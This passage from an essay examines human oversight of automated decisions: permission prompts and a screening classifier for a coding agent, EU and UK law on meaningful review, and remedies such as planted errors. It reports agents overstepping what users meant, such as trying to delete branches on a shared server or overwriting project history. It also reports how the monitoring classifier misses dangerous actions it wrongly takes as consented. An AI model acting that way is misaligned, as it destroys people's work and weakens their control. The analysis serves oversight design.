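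Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first answer seems stronger, because it would hold even if agents stopped improving.

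Tedium can also weaken the motivation that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's chats with students for three months. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections made any difference. A new interface made the task more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

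### Fewer prompts and automatic screening

Constant permission prompts can lead people to turn the checks off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August 2026 the company made its classifier the default for individual and team plans. The classifier usually blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to find a safer way. It returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

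Screening also raises the share of dangerous requests among those a person sees. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier flagged 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions and ten were dangerous, the classifier would flag about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would read about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

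The dangerous actions that the classifier misses would run without anyone seeing them. The 83% figure comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, may not have wanted the agent to overwrite the project's history, and would know this at once if they read the agent's approval request.

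Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But few of its testers were that careful, and they caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Asking typical users to approve everything the classifier passes would therefore add very little protection.

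Anthropic also reports that serious harm nobody had asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People may oversee an agent more effectively by reviewing its plan than by approving each action. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrated their supervision on planning, before the agent had written any code. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to do. But many people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because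 they see a danger, and an agent can depart from a plan after the user has approved it.

### What a request should contain

Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A bare prompt would show only the delete command and a yes-or-no choice. The table uses invented details to show what a more informative request could include.

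| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes 14 branches from the server that the whole team uses |
| What the user can't undo | Two of the branches contain work that has no other copy |
| Uncertainty | "Old branches" may have meant only the copies on your computer |
| Alternatives | Delete only your own copies, make a backup first, or delete nothing |

The first two lines give the user epistemic access, in Sterz and colleagues' terms. The alternatives add causal power, because a user who can only say yes or no can't choose the backup. Mitchell and colleagues likewise suggest that the interface could offer several options instead of one recommendation before a consequential step.

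The agent should not write the whole request. An ordinary program can count the branches and check for other copies, just as the lookup tools, not the model, supplied the screenshots at the university. Anthropic already gives its classifier some such facts, including whether a command would discard unsaved work or send code somewhere public, and the user could see them too. The uncertainty is harder to supply, because only the agent can report how it interpreted the instruction, and it may be confident and wrong.

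Wu and colleagues offer indirect support for showing approvers the concrete effects of an action. Developers who inspected diffs, which display what has changed in the code, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize risky actions, so this doesn't show that better information makes people more careful.

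A request with all four parts might take 30 seconds to read. At 100 requests a day, that is 50 minutes, and most users would soon stop reading them. Five a day would take two and a half minutes, so detailed requests are practical only if something else has already dealt with the routine ones.

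## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

EU law restricts a bank's use of software to reject loan applications without human involvement. These restrictions don't apply if an employee really reviews each case. A bank could therefore easily avoid them by having an employee approve every rejection at a glance, unless a regulator or court can tell that the employee didn't really review the cases.

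The main European and British laws contain little about how much time a reviewer gets, what evidence they see besides the system's conclusion, or whether they ever override it. Most of the detail is in guidance that regulators have written since.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court of Justice of the European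 Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right.

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. European data protection authorities tried to close it with guidelines, which are quoted in the Dutch regulator's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and the reviewer must be competent and consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't specify how long the review should take.

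The CJEU went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed her score and broadly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

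The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges observed that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score's legal status therefore depends on a factual finding about what lenders do with it.

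The ruling's test is closer than the text of Article 22 to a test of whether staff ever override the score. A signature on each refusal is weak evidence of human involvement if applicants with low scores never get loans. But the refusal rate alone can't show how carefully a lender reviews its cases. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have simply followed the score, or studied each applicant's finances and reached the same conclusion in those 98 cases. Telling these apart would require comparing their decisions with those they make on similar applications without seeing the score.

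A similar problem arises when software only chooses whom officials will investigate. Anyone it selects must go through the investigation, even if an inspector eventually clears them. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that agencies may make such selections without a specific law if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then meaningfully assesses each case. In an August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the regulator urged the Dutch tax authority to plan how it would test its selection tools against Article 22.

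### Job applicants whom nobody reads about

Article 22A of the UK GDPR now treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a token review is not enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out its test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone applies.

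Most of the employers the ICO examined believed their software only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that in practice they were making solely automated decisions. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each. Some applicants in a recruitment round can therefore receive meaningful human involvement while others do not.

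An overall override rate would not show that a manager reads only the applications a tool favours. Suppose the tool marks 200 applicants green and 800 red. The manager reads the green applications and rejects 150 of them, then rejects all 800 red ones at a glance. The override rate is 15% (150 of 1,000), which could suggest that the manager reviews the tool's recommendations carefully. But if the tool wrongly marked 40 good applicants red, the manager would reject all of them.

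The ICO lets employers either give every candidate a meaningful review or automate the decision openly and apply the safeguards in Article 22C, which include telling people about the decision and letting them challenge it before a human. A rejected applicant may well be better off with the second option than with a manager who glances at a red label. If ten minutes is enough for a sound check, checking all 800 red applications would take 133 hours. If 40 of those applicants object, checking their cases would take less than seven hours, and they can supply evidence that the tool didn't have. But the applicants who object are not necessarily the ones the tool got wrong.

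UK public bodies must also follow older rules on how officials use their discretion. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that an official who follows a system's output without reflection may unlawfully "fetter" their discretion, that is, give up a judgement the law requires them to make. Officials also have a duty to inquire into the relevant facts, which comes close to requiring an independent look. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

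### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, education, asylum and criminal proceedings. A company therefore can't avoid the article by adding a reviewer. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Article 14 does not set a minimum time for review, or require evidence from outside the system or proof that anyone ever overrides the system.

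The EU AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that this is the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it puts the duty in the wrong place. Automation bias depends partly on a system's design, but also on working conditions, which the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls. Deployers must assign competent people to oversight, but only providers have a duty to make those people aware of automation bias.

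Telling reviewers about automation bias is also a weak remedy, because it does not give them more time or a second source of evidence. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had been warned about their monitoring aid, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer was biased, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, but many decisions about people have no agreed right answer. They suggest that the technical standards now being drafted should refer to current research on automation bias.

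Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks should prevent the second reviewer from copying the first, but both may still compare the same two faces and make the same mistake.

Suppose two reviewers each accept 40% of false matches. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 16%. But suppose half of the false matches are close look-alikes, and each reviewer accepts 70% of those and 10% of the rest. Each still accepts 40% overall, but both now accept (0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 25%. The second reviewer helps, but considerably less than if the errors were unrelated. Checking a document or an alibi could help more than a second reviewer, as the wrongful arrests after face recognition searches showed.

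The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second check can be impractical when a person is walking past a camera, but a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. GDPR Article 22 already applies to solely automated decisions.

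### Tests that regulators have proposed

In its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens breaks "meaningful" down into questions that an organisation can answer about its own reviewers. How many cases must they assess in a day? Do they have information that the algorithm lacks, or can they get it? How often do they reject its output, and what happens to them when they do? The authority sets no minimum time per case, because that depends on the decision, but it says that less time makes the intervention less meaningful.

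The question about extra information is the most useful of these. The draft gives the example of software that treats an empty address field as suspicious. A reviewer may know that some people's addresses are confidential for their protection, and can contact the person if in doubt. A reviewer who is allowed to look only at the fields the software used cannot find the mistake this way.

The draft also shows how an employer can discourage overrides while formally allowing them. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff could correct its classifications, but their handbook said the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain their changes. They rarely made corrections. A regulator who read only the job description would have concluded that staff had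 the authority to override.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the final version of its whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that it covers manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and the monitoring of override rates.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more openly sceptical. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. It cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that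 police followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is reason to investigate but doesn't show how often the police should have disagreed.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has the most concrete tests. It suggests a maximum workload per shift, two independent reviewers for decisions with serious effects, and regular exercises in which reviewers face planted errors. It also recommends that auditors sample both positive and negative outcomes, which would expose the problem with the red candidates. But it is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of legal compliance.

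| Source | Time to decide | Independent evidence | Proof that overrides happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No explicit requirement | Not in the article, but guidelines expect reviewers to consider all relevant data | None in the article, but SCHUFA makes actual reliance on a score relevant |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement | None in the article, but the ICO looks at what reviewers do in practice |
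| AI Act Article 14 | No explicit requirement | None in general, but a second person for some biometric matches | Only the ability to override |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Enough for the particular decision | Asks whether reviewers can get more information than the algorithm | Suggests tracking overrides and planting errors |
| EDPS checklist | A maximum workload per shift | Two independent reviewers for serious decisions, and practice without the system | Suggests measuring overrides and planting errors |

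Planted errors are better evidence than override rates of how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who overrides 1% of outputs could be catching every error from a system that is wrong in 1% of cases, or only one error in twenty from a system that is wrong in 20%. If a tester plants 100 errors in each reviewer's queue, the first will catch all of them and the second about five. Because the tester knows the right answers, this also avoids the difficulty of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, at least for errors that everyone would recognise. The tester has to remove the planted cases before they affect a real person, and reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual.

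### The case against requiring oversight

Green thinks better guidance would not fix most laws of this kind. He argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight that governments ask of them, and that requiring it makes matters worse because an agency can adopt a flawed system by promising that a human will supervise it. He concludes that agencies should have to justify both the system and its oversight before using either.

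Kazim and Tomlinson's review of the evidence partly answers the first claim. They cite three Dutch studies in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. Civil servants in the third study followed the algorithm less; that study took place shortly after a scandal over another algorithm, which helped flag childcare benefit recipients. Kazim and Tomlinson conclude that nobody should presume automation bias just because an official works with an automated system.

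These studies don't show that officials catch errors, though. Someone who follows bad advice equally often from machines and from people has no special bias towards machines, but is still a poor check. In one of the three studies, participants were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. If that happens in real offices, human review could correct errors for one group but not another.

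A better reply is that an unreliable check can still be worth having. In Michigan, the MIDAS program's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when a human reviewer took part. Even if the reviewers caused only part of that difference, they may have spared many people a false accusation. Green can answer that the relevant comparison is with a Michigan that never adopted the program. This answer depends on his second claim, that the promise of a human check helps flawed systems get adopted.

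### Does a human check make people accept a system?

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment that offers some support for that claim. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave nearly identical estimates, and the students knew they were equally accurate on average.

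Students chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it. Being able to adjust the estimate also made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the ones with large errors, they tended to change them less.

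The students saw only short profiles of the people whose results they were predicting, so they had little chance of recognising a large error. A doctor or benefits officer with a full file might do better. The 7-point rise also measures only the students' own choices, not whether a government agency would buy a system or the public would accept it. And using an algorithm more is a benefit if the algorithm is good. Still, the experiment shows that letting people intervene can make an algorithm more attractive without improving the results, which is how Green thinks oversight rules do harm.

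Work by the researcher Madeleine Elish, quoted by the EDPS, supports Green's claim about blame. She calls the person nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to ensure that she watched the road. It is fair to blame her, but Uber shares the blame because it had given her the kind of uneventful monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about. A law that requires a reviewer but sets no standards for the reviewer's working conditions makes it easy for an employer to create such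 a job and then blame the person in it.

### Making institutions prove it first

Green's alternative has two stages. An agency first publishes a written justification for using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the algorithm improves them and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, even with a human reviewer. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency has to wait for approval before using the algorithm.

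This moves the main check to people who have weeks instead of seconds and who can reject the whole system. The EDPS takes a similar view and recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, alongside human oversight. In a later checklist, it adds that a system should not be in use if it needs frequent human correction to work properly.

Advance approval can become symbolic too. A committee that depends on the agency's own figures and has never rejected a proposal may be no better than a hurried reviewer. Johann Laux, who co-wrote the AI Act analysis, assumes that overseers will sometimes fail and has proposed safeguards including limited terms, decisions by several people and the right to challenge oversight in court. People giving advance approval also can't anticipate every case, such as a confidential address that the software flags as suspicious. Green proposes to stop relying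 on human review without evidence, not to abolish it, so this objection mostly limits what his first stage can replace.

Delay is a more serious problem. Green himself cites research in which algorithms made some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants did. If an agency's current decisions are worse than those of the proposed system, people suffer while the agency waits for approval. His proposal also covers only government, so it would not apply to the lenders in the SCHUFA case or the employers that the ICO examined.

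The evidence he asks for can be quick to collect, at least for common kinds of error. Suppose an agency wants to show that its reviewers catch at least 90% of a certain type of mistake. If they caught only 90%, the chance that they would catch 29 planted mistakes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Finding all 29 at normal working speed is therefore fairly strong evidence that the reviewers meet the standard. If they miss ten, the agency learns this before the system makes decisions about real people.

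## What has helped reviewers catch errors

An agency whose reviewers miss planted mistakes can consider several remedies that researchers have tested, though the results are mixed. Cases in which people correctly rejected a system's output offer some clues about why a remedy might work.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was a false alarm. He was at Serpukhov-15, a secret Soviet control centre, when a siren sounded and a display showed the word "LAUNCH". The early-warning satellites had reported one missile, and within minutes they reported a second, and eventually five. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a missile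 launch.

Petrov seems to have decided within about five minutes. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes him saying he and his team spent the first 15 seconds in shock. A press account held by the National Security Archive suggests that real missiles would have hit about 23 minutes after his decision. He was under time pressure, but he had several times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

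Petrov also had two reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. As Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in an article on armscontrol.ru, he understood that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense. He did not have to spend time looking this up. Soviet ground radar, which he considered more reliable than the satellites, also had not confirmed a launch. This was weak evidence at first, because the radar could detect missiles only well after they had taken off.

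Petrov's reasoning is known mainly from interviews he gave years later, in which his emphasis varied. He told one reporter about a gut feeling, and another that he had weighed how reliable the computer's information was and had been only "50/50". The accounts also differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or decided not to notify them. His commanding officer made the incident public after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the evidence that it happened doesn't rest on Petrov's word alone.

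It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov, because the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Petrov decided well under great pressure, but if Dvorkin is right, Petrov's decision was not the only check that could have stopped a false alert from starting a nuclear war.

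### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is better because researchers could examine thousands of decisions there, including the bad ones. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labels some of the riskiest cases "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated.

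For a time, a fault caused the program to calculate some scores from wrong data, such as a count of zero past events when there had been some. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

The staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results mostly supported these choices. Social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

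Reviewers were less successful when a score was too high. They investigated 57% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, which is only somewhat lower than the 66% they investigated among all calls with that label. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a "mistaken" label means only that the program would not have produced it from correct data.

The staff had heard or read what the caller reported, and they had the time and access to look up the family's history in the county's records, where the data were still correct. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well.

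A reviewer who reads a family's file and treats the automated score as one piece of information among several will often reach the right decision even if the score is wrong, and may never suspect a fault. This is encouraging, because noticing that a system has failed is much harder than forming a judgement from other evidence.

### What these reviewers had in common

Petrov and the call screeners had evidence beyond what their systems had selected for them, and they could reject the systems' output. They did not have to decide by looking harder at what the systems displayed.

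Success stories are a biased sample of human oversight. Petrov is famous because the alarm he dismissed was false. An officer who dismissed a real attack of five missiles for the same reasons would be an example of human failure, and officers who correctly dismiss minor faults get little attention. The Allegheny study avoids this bias by counting every eligible call, but it was not an experiment, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell which of the staff's advantages mattered most.

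### Answering before seeing the advice

If seeing a system's conclusion distorts a reviewer's judgement, one remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own answer first. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. In Swaroop's puzzle experiment, hurried people also accepted fewer flawed recommendations when they had answered first.

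A medical trial published in November 2026 did not find this benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. All participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

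The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but lowered its actual accuracy during the session. It was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last block it was always wrong. As a further clue in that block, the image shown with each sound came from a different recording.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who answered before seeing its answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. Because there were only two possible answers, those who answered before seeing the AI's agreed with it in the end 48% of the time. Their initial answers had not become less accurate during the session, so they were switching from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse.

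The trial doesn't show that answering first is harmful. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the standard error of the 13-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. But any large benefit from answering first should have shown up.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI, since their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Self-doubt may also explain why the puzzle experiment turned out differently, because puzzle solvers could check a recommendation against rules on the screen, while someone unsure about a heart murmur can only listen to the same sound again. An initial answer helps little if the reviewer cannot defend it. An organisation could send disagreements to a third person instead of letting the reviewer switch, but neither experiment tested that.

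Whether the AI goes before or after the physician also affects the AI's answers. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which 70 US physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4, which analysed each case either before or after the physician. A Korean newspaper report, *스탠퍼드 연구팀 “AI 먼저 보고 판단”…의사 진단 정확도 10%↑* (최, 2026), gives average accuracy as 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the physician did, and 75% without AI. When the AI went second, its results exactly matched the physician's initial diagnosis in 48% of cases, against 3% when it went first. It had apparently anchored on the physician's answer, so getting two independent opinions requires hiding each from the other.

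That trial measured physicians' average performance with a mostly helpful AI, not how many of the AI's errors they caught, so it doesn't show which order is safer. Physicians who answered first took longer, at 688 seconds per case instead of 631. Answering first weakens the AI's framing of the case, but a reviewer with only a few seconds may not have time to form an answer.

### Showing how unsure the system is

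A system can also show how uncertain it is about its conclusion. Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested this with 30 pharmacists in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025). Each pharmacist compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference picture, making 100 decisions alone and 100 with an AI that gave wrong advice in 18 cases. Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's judgment of whether the pills matched, while the other half also saw a chart of its confidence.

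The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. The figures for decisions made without AI are averages across all correctly filled bottles or all wrongly filled bottles.

| Bottle and AI advice | Without AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, AI approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
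| Right pills, AI rejects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The third row matters most for patients, because approving the wrong pills could harm someone. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the percentages represent 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the uncertainty chart and 23 out of 30 without it. That difference of two decisions is very weak evidence. The fourth row, based on 240 decisions in each group, shows a difference in the same direction.

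The chart also made pharmacists reject more bottles that were fine, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower with the chart (93.1%) than with the plain AI (94.2%). A pharmacy might accept this, since a needless second check does less harm than the wrong medicine.

It is less clear whether the chart saves time. Lester and colleagues report that pharmacists mostly decided faster with it. But *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which analysed eye movements from the same trial, found that the chart made pharmacists look at the pill photographs for longer.

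Showing the system's uncertainty reduces the influence of its answer on the reviewer. This doesn't necessarily add time, and it may work for quick decisions. The pharmacists made 200 decisions in a visit of about an hour, or less than 18 seconds for each. But it helps only if the system usually shows high uncertainty when it is wrong. If it shows low uncertainty for a wrong answer, the chart will reassure the reviewer that the answer is right.

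### Warnings and training

Warnings are the easiest remedy to introduce, and they can work when the evidence is easy to check. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI that made systematic errors helped with the first 60 samples, and participants then classified 25 more on their own.

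In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but students who read the first one followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to repeat its errors when they later worked alone. A general warning that AI can make mistakes helped in a second experiment. In a third, though, people who had both the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

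A warning given in advance need not slow down a decision, and describing a system by its error rate also changes the framing a little. But a warning mostly encourages reviewers to try harder, which helps only if they have something to check. In the task with coloured cells, anyone could check by looking at which colour was more common. If the Army had told the Patriot crew in Kuwait that one label in ten was wrong, the crew still could not have known whether the label in front of them was one of those.

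Longer training does not fully protect people from AI errors either. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes an experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Those whose AI gave flawed suggestions in three of six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got only accurate suggestions. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the experiment did not measure how much it helped.

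### Explanations

There is little evidence that explanations help reviewers notice when a system is wrong, though designers often hope they will. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Bihorac describes a study of 457 American clinicians in which biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore it.

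Explanations in fluent prose may be worse. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* summarises an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which a language model's explanations increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong. Participants often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians did best and were better at resisting wrong advice when they saw only the prediction.

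An explanation takes time to read and usually strengthens the system's framing, because it gives reasons for the conclusion and none against it. A list of the data behind it might be more useful. If the Allegheny program had displayed "previous referrals: 0" for a family with a long history, a call screener might have spotted the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues note this possibility but warn that staff might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records.

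### Planted errors

Airport security software can insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and immediately show the screener whether they caught it. This is meant to counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets, and it gives screeners feedback they would seldom get otherwise.

The signal detection model from the sections on face recognition and security alerts gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alerts are real attacks. If a manager adds 100 planted attacks, the share of alerts that need action rises from 1% to 10%. For a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 who wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion k then falls from 3.81 to 2.21. The reviewer would catch 24% of attacks instead of 1%, but would also act on about 1% of false alerts instead of almost none. Real reviewers do not adjust their criterion this precisely, but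 planted errors should still lead them to lower it.

Reviewers may need such direct feedback because they learn little from ordinary experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, so the labels were meaningless. The doctors saw the result after each patient, but still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" group.

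Planting errors gives the reviewer more work, 10% more alerts in this example, and does not change how any particular case is framed. It could still help with decisions that take seconds, because reviewers learn beforehand, but it can't give them evidence they lack. An organisation that can't reliably withdraw an alert, as with the cancelled school alert in Baltimore County, should not plant one.

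### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when they have different evidence, as the extra pilot on the Lion Air flight did when he watched where the plane was going. The organisation must also decide what happens when the two disagree. If each reviewer would stop 60% of false alerts and mistakenly cancel 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, letting either reviewer cancel an alert would stop 84% of false alerts but also cancel 19% of true ones. Requiring both to agree before cancelling would reduce those figures to 36% and 1%.

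| Rule | False alerts stopped | True alerts cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Either of two can stop the action | 84% | 19% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 36% | 1% |

The second rule suits an irreversible action such as firing a missile at an unidentified aircraft, unless failing to act would be just as deadly. The third suits cases where missing an alert is the greater danger. Both rules require the reviewers to judge separately.

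A second reviewer need not double the time a decision takes, because two people can review the same case in parallel. But when there are only seconds to decide, the second reviewer must already be watching, and somebody has to combine the two answers. Few organisations can pay for that around the clock.

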